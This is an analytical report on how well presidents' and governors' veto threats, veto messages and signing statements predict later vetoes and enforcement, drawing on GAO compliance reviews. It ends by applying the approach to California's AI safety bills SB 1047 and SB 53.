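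Other evidence suggests that such signatures do happen. *The Bait and Switch* (Jarvis 2016), a study of Bill Clinton's threats, reports that presidents on average fail to carry out about 8 percent of their threats after Congress has stood firm. Jimmy Carter backed down on 2 threats out of 12, while Kennedy, Johnson, Nixon and Ford never did. Clinton backed down on 2 out of 54. The rest of his record looks much like the earlier presidents'. When Congress compromised, he signed 12 bills and vetoed 2. When it stood firm, he vetoed 22 bills. In the 16 cases where it gave in, he never vetoed the result, although in some of them Congress had dropped the bill, so there was nothing to veto.

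No president vetoed a bill after Congress made full concessions. This is the most encouraging result here for anyone who wants to take stated objections at face value, because if the objections were pretexts, presidents would sometimes have found a new one after Congress met the old. However, the coders consulted signing statements and veto messages when they rated the concessions. A veto message lists whatever the president still dislikes, so a vetoed bill may have been less likely to get the top rating than the same bill would have been if he had signed it.

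But presidents usually signed the partly accommodated bills, so their original demands overstated what they needed. Matthews' coordination model predicts this, while Ingberman and Yao's commitment model fails as a general account. Applying the weights to all 106 threatened bills gives an estimated 325 in the full set. About 10 percent of these had outcomes that Matthews' model rules out, compared with 72 percent for Ingberman and Yao's. Most of the coordination model's failures are easy to explain, because legislators who expect to win an override have little reason to bargain. Of the 33 bills on which Congress conceded nothing, it overrode the veto on 6 and came within ten votes of doing so on 12 more.

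Cameron and colleagues conclude that binding pledges, such as George H. W. Bush's "read my lips" promise on taxes, are rare. Polling suggests one reason is that a president who backs down from a veto threat is usually doing what more people want. Rice and Kernell (2019), in *Presidents' Vetoes and Audience Costs*, found 36 survey questions that asked whether the president should carry out a particular threat. On average, 39 percent of respondents wanted him to and 48 percent did not. In the surveys that recorded party, an average of only 54 percent of his own party wanted him to.

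Members of Congress may punish a president for not carrying out a veto threat more than voters do. Jarvis argues that after Dwight Eisenhower failed to carry out a threat in 1958, Congress revived proposals that earlier threats had killed, and Eisenhower had to veto a number of bills before Congress took him seriously again. If so, it helps to know a president's record of carrying out threats as well as his views on the bill.

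Presidents made only 12 of the 106 threats while their own party controlled both chambers of Congress. Newsom and Hochul are Democrats who deal with Democratic legislatures, so the federal record is an imperfect guide to them.

### Which objections Congress meets

A bill can contain many provisions, and a president may care about only one. Two later studies followed individual provisions instead of whole bills.

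Hassell and Kernell (2016), in *Why President Trump may threaten vetoes on spending bills to promote his policy agenda*, summarize their research on 989 riders, which are extra policies that legislators attach to annual spending bills. Riders are a hard test for veto threats because Congress and the president both need the spending bill to become law, so a threat may not seem credible. Hassell and Kernell nevertheless estimate that a threat raises the chance that Congress removes a rider before final passage from 18 percent to 58 percent. The threats had little or no effect in the House. In the Senate, where a minority can block legislation, they made filibusters more likely and senators more likely to drop the rider. On this account, threats work partly by showing the president's allies in Congress what to fight.

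The threats may not have caused all of the 40-point difference. Presidents choose which riders to threaten, and they may choose ones their party was already determined to defeat. The estimate adjusts for some differences between threatened and unthreatened riders, but the researchers could not assign threats at random.

*Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress* (Guenther and Kernell, 2021) traced ordinary legislation from 1985 to 2016 and found that Congress removed about half of the provisions that presidents had threatened, a far larger share than for comparable provisions that were not threatened. It also gives figures on threatened bills that never passed, which the earlier study lacked. Presidents threatened 844 policy bills, a count that excludes spending bills, and more than three-quarters never passed. Of the 186 that reached the president's desk, presidents signed 133, or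 about 72 percent, and 8 more became law over a veto.

Presidents must have signed many bills that still contained something they had objected to. About half of the threatened provisions survived in the bills that passed, and they are unlikely to have all been in the minority of bills that presidents refused to sign. This is consistent with the 83 percent estimate for partly accommodated bills. A threat against one provision is therefore better evidence that Congress will remove it than that the president will veto the bill if it stays.

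### Who makes the threat, and when

The wording of a written veto threat is strongly related to what the president does. The Congressional Research Service's *Veto Threats and Vetoes in the George W. Bush and Obama Administrations* compares stronger and weaker threats in Statements of Administration Policy on non-spending bills.

| Outcome | President would veto | Advisors would recommend a veto |
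|---|---|---|
| Signed by Bush | 1 | 16 |
| Vetoed by Bush | 7 | 1 |
| Signed by Obama | 4 | 17 |
| Vetoed by Obama | 5 | 2 |
| Share vetoed, both presidents | 70.6% | 8.3% |

A forecaster who ignored the wording would expect a veto 28 percent of the time (15 of 53 cases), which is a poor forecast for either group. The percentages are imprecise because the Congressional Research Service counted each statement separately, and its tallies of threatened vetoes vary slightly from one passage to another. Three of the bills that Bush vetoed drew two threats each, so the 70.6 percent is based on fewer than 17 different bills. These problems are too small to explain the gap between the groups.

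Part of the gap may come from what the threats were about. Based on percentages from the Congressional Research Service, roughly 62 of the 67 threats in the president's own name targeted whole bills, and only about 5 targeted particular provisions. Congress can't resolve an objection to a whole bill by amending it. Threats from advisors were more often about one provision, especially under Bush. In 2009, for example, the Obama administration told the House that it supported a defense bill, but that advisors would recommend a veto if one provision stayed in.

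In *Veto Rhetoric*, Kernell goes further and describes every threat in these statements as a counteroffer, with alternative language that would let the president sign. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that 92 percent of Obama's threats concerned the whole bill, unless the alternatives amounted to a different bill. For forecasting, whether a threat concerns one provision or the whole bill matters more than whether it is called a counteroffer. Readers can infer from an objection to one provision what change would meet it, while an objection to the whole bill is closer to the rejections in principle described in the previous section.

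The absence of a threat is weaker evidence than its presence. Only about half of the 24 vetoes by Bush and Obama followed a written threat of this kind. In the 1945–1992 data, researchers found no threat before 93 of the 162 vetoes. Most of those 93 vetoes were of ordinary bills, but presidents had made threats before 18 of their 26 vetoes of landmark bills.

The earlier data suggest that presidents often sign bills after Congress has made only partial concessions, whereas the political scientist John Gilmour concludes in *Sequential Veto Bargaining and Blame Game Politics as Explanations of Presidential Vetoes* that presidents almost always mean their veto threats. Timing explains the apparent contradiction. Gilmour examined 86 major laws from six Congresses between 1987 and 2000, using newspaper reports from the time each one passed. Only one passed with a veto threat still standing, and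 reporters had not called a veto certain for any of them.

Both can be true because Gilmour counted threats still in force at final passage, and the other researchers counted threats made at any point. A president may threaten a bill in March, win half of what he wanted by September, and let the threat lapse. A forecaster should compare the date of the objection with the date of the text. If the president repeats the objection after seeing the final version, he will very probably veto the bill. If he last raised it several drafts ago, it may have been an opening bargaining position.

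### When the president expects the bill to come back

A veto can be part of the bargaining. In what Cameron calls sequential veto bargaining, Congress learns from a veto that the president is tougher than it had thought, and it returns with a bill closer to his position. The president can exploit this by vetoing a bill he prefers to the existing law, in the hope of getting a better one. His stated objection would then be a bluff, even though he carried out the veto.

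Whether this is worthwhile depends on the chance that no second bill will come. Cameron and McCarty work through an example that fits the earlier program, with a preferred amount of $100 million for Congress and nothing without a bill. A moderate president prefers $60 million and an extreme one prefers $25 million. Congress first sends a bill for $100 million, and if he vetoes it and bargaining continues, it sends one for $50 million. The extreme president always vetoes the first bill, which is too far from what he wants. The moderate president compares two options:

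- If he signs, he gets $100 million, which is 40 away from his preference.
- If he vetoes, he gets either $50 million, which is 10 away, or nothing, which is 60 away.

Let ρ be the probability that the bill dies after the veto. Signing is the better choice when

40 ≤ 10 × (1 − ρ) + 60 × ρ, that is, when ρ ≥ 0.6

If at least 60 percent of vetoed bills die, a moderate president signs the first bill, so Congress can infer from a veto that the president is extreme. If fewer die, a moderate has a reason to veto too, and a veto becomes harder to interpret. The threshold depends on the amounts in the example, but the same reasoning applies to other amounts.

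A governor who vetoed an average California bill as a tactic in 2024 would probably have ended up with nothing, since the previous section roughly estimated that at most 19 percent of the bills vetoed that year got a second decision within a year. He would have had little to gain from pretending, which makes the objections in routine veto messages more believable. Important bills are different because their sponsors have the backing to try again. Cameron and McCarty derive from the model that Congress makes smaller concessions when it passes an important bill again, and that presidents are more likely to veto such a bill a second time. A forecaster should therefore be more suspicious of the objections to a famous bill than of those to an obscure one.

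The model also implies that vetoes of important bills should become rarer as a session ends, because a president gains nothing from a tough reputation he will have no chance to use. Newsom's veto rate offers only weak support for this. It was below his average in 2026, his last year, but it was lower still in 2021, and it covers all bills, not just important ones.

Clinton's vetoes give some support to the idea that a president's objections stay the same after a veto. Of the 24 bills he vetoed after a threat, Congress returned to the subject of 10. According to Jarvis, it compromised with him on 8 of those and gave in to his demands on 2. Congress did not pursue similar legislation in the other 14 cases, so nobody found out whether meeting his objections would have been enough. The 10 it revisited were mostly conflicts over budgets and other legislation that both sides needed, which is why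 Congress came back to them.

### Bills that Congress wants the president to veto

Legislators sometimes send the president a popular bill because they want him to veto it and voters to hold the veto against him. Timothy Groseclose and Nolan McCarty modeled this "blame-game veto" in 2001. In their model, Congress knows whether the president is moderate or extreme, but voters do not. If he is extreme, Congress passes a bill that a moderate would sign, and his veto shows voters that he is extreme. The tactic works best when voters think he is more moderate than he is. It also requires him to care more about the policy than Congress does, because otherwise Congress would rather enact a law than provoke a veto. Groseclose and McCarty found that presidents lost about two points of approval after vetoing major bills.

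The family leave bill that George H. W. Bush vetoed shortly before the 1992 election is the usual example. Bush had said he opposed it, and the Democrats in Congress lacked the votes to override him. The party campaigned on the veto, won the presidency, and enacted family leave in 1993.

Researchers disagree about how common such vetoes are. In *New Directions in Veto Bargaining*, Cameron and Gibson (2020) find relatively few in the twentieth century, counting only prominent vetoes that came shortly before a presidential election and led to a hopeless override attempt. Gilmour reasons instead that a veto may be a miscalculation if Congress passes the bill without knowing whether the president will sign it, but not if everybody knows a veto is coming. He read the press coverage of vetoed bills from the same six Congresses and found 30 for which observers called a veto certain, 17 that the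 president had promised or threatened to veto, and 13 for which there was real doubt. The first two groups made up about 60 percent of the vetoes he considered important enough to study.

This is strong evidence that most vetoes in that period did not come from Congress misjudging the president. As Gilmour points out, it is weaker evidence that Congress wanted the president to be blamed. Legislators may pass a doomed bill because they believe in it, or because their own supporters expect it. Cameron and Gibson stress supporters' expectations. They count 34 attempts to override vetoes between 1975 and 2018 that fell short by more than a tenth of the required votes. Legislators who only wanted to make law should hardly ever have made such attempts. They also point to the 54 votes in four years by House Republicans to repeal all or part of Barack Obama's health care law. The repeated votes weren't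 needed to establish Obama's opposition, but Republican voters may have wanted to see persistence.

In all of these cases, the president's objection can be sincere and can predict his decision perfectly. It can't predict the next bill, because the sponsors don't want to meet the objection. A second veto of an unchanged bill then shows only that neither side has changed its position, and it should not be counted as a failure of the stated reason.

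Blame games should be less common where one party controls both branches, because a legislature gains less from embarrassing a governor of its own party. When a Democratic legislature passes a bill that Newsom or Hochul is sure to veto, the sponsors are more likely trying to please a constituency or pressure the governor for the following year.

### Constitutional objections in the early republic

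The reasons presidents give for vetoes may also depend on which reasons their contemporaries consider respectable. Many historians and political scientists believe that early presidents deferred to Congress on policy and used the veto only to protect the Constitution. On this view, the constitutional objections in early veto messages were the real reasons, and presidents only later began to use vetoes as a policy tool.

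McCarty (2002) reexamined this account. If presidents refrained from vetoing bills over policy disagreements, Congress should have passed more laws against their wishes in the early period than afterwards. If early vetoes were only about the Constitution, they should have had little to do with competition for voters. Cameron and McCarty report that the 2002 study found support for the blame-game model in the early republic, and that this model did better than one in which Congress misjudges what the president will accept.

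This makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that some constitutional objections were pretexts in disputes about policy or elections. A president could believe that a bill was unconstitutional and also gain from saying so, and a pattern across many vetoes cannot reveal what he believed about one of them. Still, where custom allows only one acceptable reason for a veto, every president will give that reason whatever he thinks, so nobody can use it to tell sincere objectors from the others. In the terms of the first section, the likelihood ratio of such a reason is close to 1.

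Governors can now veto a bill on any ground, so a constitutional objection is more informative than it was when custom required one. But a governor with another motive may still choose one because it sounds less partisan than a policy objection and shows no hostility to the bill's aims. The objection is more useful when it identifies a particular clause, because a sponsor can then remove the clause and see whether the governor still objects.

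### Objections before and after the veto

No study directly compares the accuracy of veto threats with that of veto messages. The reasons for trusting threats more come from differences in the speaker's position.

A president who threatens a veto may soon have to act on what he said. If Congress removes the provision he complained about and he vetoes the bill anyway, legislators will notice within the same session and have less reason to bargain over his next objection. After a final veto, often nobody tests his explanation, and if the bill never returns, he risks no more by giving a false reason than a true one.

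A president who threatens a veto to get a better bill has to mention everything that would stop him from signing, since Congress can't fix what it doesn't know about. A veto message only has to justify one veto, so it may leave out objections that the president later raises against the successor bill. This would explain why presidents did not veto bills after Congress had met every objection in the threat. There is less reason to expect the same after sponsors have met every objection in a veto message.

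Veto threats are prone to exaggeration. A president who is bluffing demands more than he needs, and bills that meet only some of his demands usually become law. A forecaster can correct for this by treating the demands in a threat as enough to secure a signature but more than the president requires. Veto messages may be less exaggerated, since there is no longer a bill to improve, but they are more likely to be incomplete.

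When an executive expects a bill's sponsor to try again, his veto message is in effect a threat against the next version, and he has the same reasons to be specific and to ask for too much. Newsom's objections to the farm labor bill that Ash Kalra narrowed and brought back seem to have worked this way. An executive who never expects to see the bill again has no such reasons. In California, the veto message is often the only public record of the governor's view, because his staff and legislators do much of their bargaining in private. Possible signs that he expects another version include an invitation to work on one, a named defect, or a date after which he would reconsider.

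## What signing statements show about later enforcement

Veto threats and veto messages help forecasters judge whether a bill will become law. Once a bill is signed, the signing statement is the official explanation relevant to whether agencies will do what the law requires.

Presidents have seldom refused outright to carry out a law. *Executive Defiance of "Unconstitutional" Laws*, by the law professor Christopher May (2000), counts ten refusals on constitutional grounds from 1789 to 1973 and ten more from 1974 to 1980. His *Presidential Defiance of Unconstitutional Laws* (1994) reports that Jimmy Carter refused to comply with five statutes he had signed himself. Since then, presidents have objected to parts of new laws in hundreds of signing statements. May notes that they do not always follow through, so a forecaster needs to know how often they do.

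### Three kinds of statement

*Signing Statements and Presidentializing Legislative History* (de Figueiredo and Stiglitz, 2017) describes three kinds into which scholars commonly sort presidential signing statements. In a celebratory statement, the president praises the law and the people who passed it. In an interpretive statement, he explains how he reads a provision. In a constitutional statement, he objects that a provision violates the Constitution, and he often tells agencies to treat it differently from how Congress wrote it. The last two overlap because a president may choose an unusual reading to avoid a constitutional problem.

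A celebratory statement predicts ordinary enforcement. So does the signature, which means the praise should barely change a forecast.

An interpretive signing statement predicts that agencies will enforce the law as the president reads it. When George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law against corporate fraud, he wrote that the executive branch would read its ban on "corruptly" obstructing justice as requiring proof of a criminal state of mind. Anyone could later check prosecutors' filings to see whether prosecutors accepted that burden.

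A constitutional signing statement predicts that agencies will depart from the text, and some presidents say exactly how. De Figueiredo and Stiglitz give the example of a large spending law that Barack Obama signed in March 2009. He wrote that agencies did not need permission from congressional committees to spend the money, so a reader could predict that they would not wait for it. Such departures have official legal backing. The Justice Department's *Presidential Authority to Decline to Execute Unconstitutional Statutes* (1994) treats it as uncontroversial that a president may sometimes decline to enforce a statute he considers unconstitutional. May disagrees and argues that the framers of the Constitution rejected any such power.

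An objection in a signing statement is also less informative when the president objects often. Bill Clinton raised constitutional concerns in 70 of his 381 statements (18 percent), George H. W. Bush in 107 of 228 (47 percent), and George W. Bush, by September 2007, in 118 of 152 (78 percent). An objection from Clinton was therefore a better sign that the White House had a real concern about the law.

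Some objections pass from one president to the next. Good Authority's *When Trump signs bills into law, he objects to scores of provisions* notes that Donald Trump objected to clauses that let congressional committees veto spending, as Eisenhower, Johnson and Nixon had, and to limits on moving detainees out of Guantánamo, as Obama had. Stock objections like these help identify long-standing agency practice but do little to predict what a particular president will do next.

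### What agencies did with 29 provisions

The best evidence on enforcement comes from *Presidential Signing Statements Accompanying the Fiscal Year 2006 Appropriations Acts* (June 2007), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Two committee chairmen had asked GAO to examine the spending laws for fiscal year 2006.

Bush had issued statements on 11 of the 12 acts, and GAO's lawyers found 160 provisions in those acts that he had specifically objected to. They set aside 31 that would have been hard to check, including all those he had opposed as intruding on his general authority as commander in chief, and one that later events had overtaken. From the remaining 128 they chose 19, covering each act and 11 of the 12 kinds of objection they had identified. For 18 of the 19, they wrote to the responsible agency's general counsel to ask how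 the agency had complied and to request the documents.

Agencies had carried out 10 of the 19 provisions as written and had failed to carry out 6. The other 3 had not required action because the events that would have triggered them never happened. For example, the Interior Department had to promptly ask Congress to replace any money it diverted to emergency repairs, but it diverted none.

Three of the six failures show how different they could be:

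- Congress told the Border Patrol to move its checkpoints around Tucson at least every seven days, so that people could not predict where they would be. Bush wrote that the executive branch would treat this as advisory. Some checkpoints stayed longer than a week, and others had only one approved site. The agency briefly shut those down to satisfy what its officials called the "advisory provision".
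- The Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, which insures private pensions, needed approval from the appropriations committees before it could commit more than about $297 million to administrative expenses. Bush wrote that such clauses required only notice. The corporation committed about $381 million and notified the committees.
- The Defense Department had 21 days to answer questions from certain congressional subcommittees, and it took 38 days to answer one of the two it received. Bush had objected that he could withhold sensitive information. The department blamed the lateness on "a delay in staffing".

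If we leave out the provisions that were not triggered, agencies failed to carry out 6 of 16, or 37.5 percent. So few cases cannot fix the rate precisely. The usual 95 percent interval contains every true rate *p* that would make 6 out of 16 an unsurprising result:

|0.375 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / 16)

This holds for any *p* from about 0.185 to 0.61, so agencies might be ignoring fewer than one in five of the provisions that presidents object to, or more than half.

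*Presidential Signing Statements: Agency Implementation of Ten Provisions of Law*, which GAO published in December 2007, covered ten more provisions picked by the same chairmen. One applied to two agencies, making 11 instances. GAO found that agencies had complied in 6 and had not yet complied in 3, and that the provision was not triggered in the other 2. In the 3 instances of noncompliance, the agencies told GAO they planned to comply but gave no dates.

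GAO's general counsel combined the two reviews in testimony to a House subcommittee in March 2008, *Presidential Signing Statements: Agency Implementation of Selected Provisions of Law*. The testimony covers 29 provisions and 21 agencies. It tested no new provisions, though it is sometimes read as a third study. Of the 30 instances, agencies had complied in 16 and failed to comply in 9, and 5 were not triggered. Excluding those 5, the failure rate was 9 in 25, or 36 percent, with an interval from about 20 to 55 percent.

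One of the successes came only after GAO asked about it. A 2005 law extended whistleblower protections to employees of the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and required both to post notices about them. When GAO wrote to the commission about its notices, the commission's lawyers checked them, found that they left out the new rights, and corrected them, more than two years after the law passed. The Energy Department had still not updated its posters. The president's objection applied to both agencies, so it can't explain why only one complied.

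### What the failure rate leaves out

GAO declined in all three documents to conclude that the signing statements had caused the failures. It had examined only provisions to which Bush objected, and agencies also miss deadlines and neglect reports that no president has complained about. GAO's figures don't show how often agencies fail to carry out comparable provisions that drew no objection. If that rate is 20 percent, an objection raises the odds of failure from 0.25 to about 0.56. If it is 36 percent, the same as for the provisions GAO examined, an objection has no predictive value.

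Congress required the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to create a registry of contractors willing to do disaster work, with details including whether women or disadvantaged people owned them. Bush objected to the provision because it dealt with race and gender. Fourteen months later, FEMA had no such registry and planned to adapt an existing government database. That database already recorded who owned each firm, but it lacked the area each firm served and the size of the bonds it could post, and Bush had stated no objection to collecting those details. GAO counted this as a failure, but Bush's stated reason would not have helped anyone predict it.

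The Agriculture Department moved money to its chief information officer after notifying the committees, without seeking the approval the law required. This was what President Bush had called for in his signing statement objecting to the requirement, but the statement was not the reason. Officials told GAO that they had handled such transfers this way since at least the 1980s. In 1983, the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that one chamber of Congress could not overturn an executive decision by itself, and presidents have taken this to mean that committee approval clauses do not bind them.

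A forecaster can use such an objection whether or not it caused anything, just as the host in the first section could use an excuse without knowing whether it was true. But some kinds of objection are more useful than others, and GAO's case descriptions let us compare them.

| Ground of objection | Carried out | Not carried out | Not triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee approval (*Chadha*) | 0 | 3 | 1 |
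| Control of the executive branch, including consulting and advising Congress | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| National security, foreign relations, law enforcement | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Other constitutional grounds | 4 | 0 | 0 |

These are the 19 provisions from June 2007. Agencies ignored all three triggered clauses that required committee approval, but only 3 of the other 13. Because GAO sampled nearly every kind of objection, it gave rare kinds more weight than their numbers would justify. Committee approval clauses made up about 70 of Bush's 160 objections, or 44 percent, but only 3 of the 16 triggered cases. Weighting the two groups by their real shares gives

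0.44 × 100% + 0.56 × 23% ≈ 57%

This is well above 37.5 percent. The new figure is no more precise than the old one, since three cases can't show that agencies always ignore these clauses. If the true rate were 44 percent, which is possible even with three failures in three cases, the weighted figure would fall to about 32 percent. Still, a forecaster judging a single provision should first ask what kind of objection it drew.

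The wording of an objection may also help predict enforcement. In 8 of the 16 triggered cases, Bush told agencies to treat the provision as optional or as requiring only notice, and they failed to carry out 4. In the other 8, he wrote only that the executive branch would read the provision consistently with some constitutional power or requirement, and they failed to carry out 2. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 60 percent of the time, so the details of the failures are more persuasive than the count. The Border Patrol, the pension corporation and the Agriculture Department all departed from the law in roughly the way Bush had described. The two failures after vague objections were the late letter and the omission of Iraq war costs from a budget document. The Defense Department said it omitted the costs because they were too uncertain to estimate.

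Todd Garvey, a lawyer at the Congressional Research Service, reached a similar conclusion. In a passage that the R Street Institute quotes, he advised Congress to watch what the executive branch does and pay less attention to the "vague and generalized assertions of authority" typical of signing statements.

Even a specific instruction often had no visible effect. Bush wrote that the Treasury should treat Congress's order to oppose certain foreign loans as advisory, but the Treasury sent out the instructions Congress wanted. Although he wrote that the State Department need not consult Congress before spending money on a Middle East foundation, it did. He directed the inspector general for Iraq reconstruction to stay away from several kinds of sensitive material, but that office told GAO that it had never held back an investigation because of the statement. Agencies depend on Congress for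 next year's money, which may be why they often comply with requests the president has told them they can ignore.

### A study that would settle it

A better study would compare provisions that drew an objection with similar ones that did not:

1. List every provision in about ten years of spending laws that requires an agency to do something checkable by a certain date, such as sending a report or seeking approval.
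2. Match each provision that drew an objection with one that did not, from the same agency and with the same kind of duty. Clauses that Congress repeats every year are the best material, because one president may object to a clause that another accepts in silence.
3. Have people who do not know which provisions drew objections judge whether the agency complied, and allow for provisions that were not triggered.
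4. Ask the agencies for the instructions they sent to their staff, to see whether officials relied on the statement.

A study would need about 120 triggered provisions in each group to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between a failure rate of 36 percent and one of 20 percent. GAO's 128 checkable provisions would have included about 108 triggered ones if agencies had triggered them as often as the ones GAO sampled. The comparison group would take the most work to assemble.

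Matching would not remove every difference. Agencies help draft the president's objections, so a president may object mostly to duties an agency already dislikes and would have neglected anyway. The estimate would then overstate the statement's effect, though a forecaster could still use the result. The estimate could instead be too low if presidents write instructions mainly to agencies they expect to resist them.

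### Courts and the scholarly debate

The White House has long hoped that signing statements would influence judges. In 1986, Attorney General Edwin Meese persuaded a legal publisher to print them alongside the congressional documents that lawyers use to interpret statutes. De Figueiredo and Stiglitz counted citations to the statements in the Supreme Court and the federal appeals courts and found one for every 7,500 non-criminal cases. Judges appointed by Republicans tended to cite statements by Republican presidents, while judges appointed by Democrats showed no such preference. Courts mostly used the statements to support a reading that the text or the congressional record already favored, and de Figueiredo and Stiglitz found no case in which a court used one to override plain statutory language.

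GAO searched all reported federal cases from 1945 to May 2007 and found about 137 opinions that mentioned a signing statement. More than a third of them mentioned statements on just three laws. So when a president's reading of a law prevails, it is probably because agencies act on it and nobody stops them, not because judges defer to it.

The law professors Curtis Bradley and Eric Posner argued in 2006 that signing statements are ordinary communication. A president who explains his objections in writing claims no power that he would lack if he had kept quiet or told his officials in private. If they are right, stopping presidents from issuing the statements would remove a warning without improving enforcement. Their argument also suggests that a law signed without comment may still go unenforced, because the president may have given the same instructions privately.

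The political scientists Christopher Kelley and Bryan Marshall are more inclined to see signing statements as a tool of presidential power. They argue that a signing statement gives the president the last move after Congress has finished with the text, and they found that presidents press constitutional and interpretive points harder later in their terms. Neither claim establishes whether agencies follow the statements.

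*Judicial Review of Presidential Agency Instructions* (Gardner and Thrower, 2023) offers indirect evidence about later enforcement. It followed every non-commemorative law Congress passed from 1981 to 2020 and recorded each year whether the Supreme Court reviewed it. A law's chance of review in any one year was 0.07 percent. An objection in a signing statement roughly doubled that chance, after adjustments for the law's length, importance, subject and other factors. The increase appeared only when the Court's median justice was ideologically distant from the president who had signed the law.

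Gardner and Thrower reason that the justices step in because they expect agencies to follow the president. If so, the pattern should be strongest for agencies that the president controls closely. They found a statistically significant effect for those agencies (a coefficient of 3.27, with a standard error of 1.42) and an insignificant one for more independent agencies (1.57, with a standard error of 1.61). But the two coefficients differ by 1.70, with a standard error of about 2.1, so the data do not show that the effect differs between the two groups. The study is good evidence that a legal fight is more likely over laws the president has objected to, but weak evidence about whether agencies obey the president. Gardner and Thrower call the implementation of presidential directives "severely under-studied".

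One signing statement that predicted enforcement very well concerned a 2002 law allowing Americans born in Jerusalem to have "Israel" recorded as their birthplace in their passports. George W. Bush wrote that he would treat the provision as advisory and that policy on Jerusalem had not changed, and the State Department sent its overseas posts a cable to the same effect. The Supreme Court struck down the provision in 2015. Few objections share all the features of this one, which named the provision, the substitute policy and the constitutional power at stake, and which a single department that answered to Bush would carry out.

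### Governors' signing messages

Governors also praise, interpret and object to bills when they sign them. Their messages are most useful to forecasters when the governor asks for action, for example by directing an agency to carry out the law in a certain way or asking legislators for a follow-up bill to fix it.

Such messages are unusual in California. Newsom attached one to 24 of the 794 bills he signed in 2025, about 3 percent, if Micheli's list is complete. Writing one is therefore some evidence that he or his staff saw a problem.

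A forecaster can check a direction to an agency the way GAO did, but also needs to know who enforces the law. California's voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor. If the attorney general enforces an AI law, the governor can't order that office to be lenient with a company, whatever he writes when he signs the bill.

A request for a follow-up bill is easier to check than a constitutional reservation. Legislatures publish the text of every bill, the votes on it and the governor's decision, and the session ends on a known date. An observer can check a reservation only if a situation arises in which it matters and the agency reveals what it did. Someone then has to decide whether giving notice instead of seeking approval, or answering in 38 days instead of 21, counts as a refusal to follow the law. GAO set aside 31 of 160 provisions as too hard to check, even though it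 could write to agencies' lawyers with the backing of two committee chairmen.

Whether a governor's requested change becomes law is mostly a measure of his influence over legislators. A forecaster should therefore estimate separately whether a legislator will introduce a bill that makes the change, whether both chambers will pass it, and whether the governor will sign it. He is almost certain to sign a bill that does what he asked for, and a veto would be strong evidence against his stated reason.

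California's climate disclosure law, Senate Bill 253, requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions. When Newsom signed it in October 2023, he wrote that its deadlines were probably unworkable, and he directed his administration to work with the bill's author and the Legislature on changes the next year. In 2024, the administration proposed a two-year delay. Legislators refused and passed a bill, which Newsom signed, that gave the state's air regulator six more months to write the rules but still required companies to start reporting in 2026.

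His message correctly predicted a follow-up bill and its subject, but anyone who read it and expected the deadlines for companies to move would have been wrong. As with the veto threats in the previous section, the executive's words predicted the direction of the change better than its size.

Legislators often revise large new laws without being asked, so when they make a change the governor requested, they might have made it anyway. Colorado's governor asked for changes when he signed the state's AI law in 2024, but industry groups were asking for them too. A researcher could measure what a request adds by comparing the 24 bills that Newsom signed with a message in 2025 to similar bills he signed without one, and counting how many in each group the Legislature amended in 2026. Newsom was in office for that whole session, so the record is complete.

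## California's AI bills, 2023 to 2026: the reasons given and what followed

Newsom has acted on enough AI bills for a forecaster to test, as was done above for the climate law, whether the reason he gave for one decision would have predicted his next decision on the same aim. Four subjects came up again after a veto: the safety of the most powerful models, AI in the workplace, driverless trucks, and children's use of chatbots. The forecaster also needs to know how the bill and the political pressure changed between the two decisions.

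Newsom's first major decision on AI was the September 2023 executive order that he later cited when he vetoed the call center bill. According to the recitals of the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), the 2023 order led to guidelines for buying AI products, required training, reports on the state's workforce, and pilot projects. It required little of AI companies, and Newsom could cite the work under way when he vetoed bills a year later.

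### The objections to SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat whose San Francisco district includes the most prominent AI companies, wrote Senate Bill 1047 to prevent AI from causing catastrophes. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, it applied to models that cost at least $100 million and took 10^26 computing operations to train, and to versions that someone had spent at least $10 million modifying. Kuang writes that the bill would have required developers to accept outside safety audits and build a "kill switch" for shutting a model down in an emergency, and would have made their legal liability for harm clearer. Several of the largest developers fought the bill fiercely, though others did not.

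Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate, the burden it put on them and the evidence behind it, and he said what he would accept. The table compares each passage with the next step to expect from him if he meant it, and with Senate Bill 53, the law he signed a year later.

| Passage in the message | What he should do next if he meant it | SB 53 (2025) |
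|---|---|---|
| The bill covered only the largest models, and smaller ones may be as dangerous | Favor a bill that covers models by risk, whatever their size | Not met: it kept a size threshold |
| It ignored whether a system works in high-risk settings, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data | Favor duties that depend on use | Not met |
| It applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system | Accept lighter duties | Met: developers mainly publish and report |
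| No "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI informed it | Sign after experts have studied the question | Met: experts reported in June 2025 |
| Rules must keep pace with the technology | Want a way to revise the rules | Met: a state department reviews the definitions every year |
| A California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress does not act | Sign a state law while Congress does nothing | Held |
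| Bad actors must face severe, clear and enforceable consequences | Want real penalties | Partly met: fines of up to $1 million per violation |

Newsom complained that SB 1047 left out small models and treated large ones too strictly. Moving the computing threshold in either direction would have eased one complaint and worsened the other. A rule based on how people use a system might have met both, but it would have been a different bill, because Wiener wanted developers to take precautions before anyone used the model. Newsom's complaint that the bill couldn't keep pace with the technology was also weaker than it looked, because SB 1047 let a state agency reset the threshold starting in 2027.

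The message contains no specific objection to outside audits, the kill switch or liability. A sponsor who took it literally would have dropped the size threshold and kept those three requirements.

### SB 53: the threshold stayed and the audits went

Wiener's SB 53 largely exempts the case Newsom had warned about, a small company with a dangerous specialized model. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in SB 1047, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

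Under SB 53, large developers must publish a framework for managing safety and assessing catastrophic risk. By Kuang's account, a risk counts as catastrophic if it could kill at least 50 people, involve chemical or biological weapons, or cause theft or damage worth over $1 billion. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. SB 53 does not require audits or a kill switch. Kuang calls it a compromise that requires transparency instead of regulatory control.

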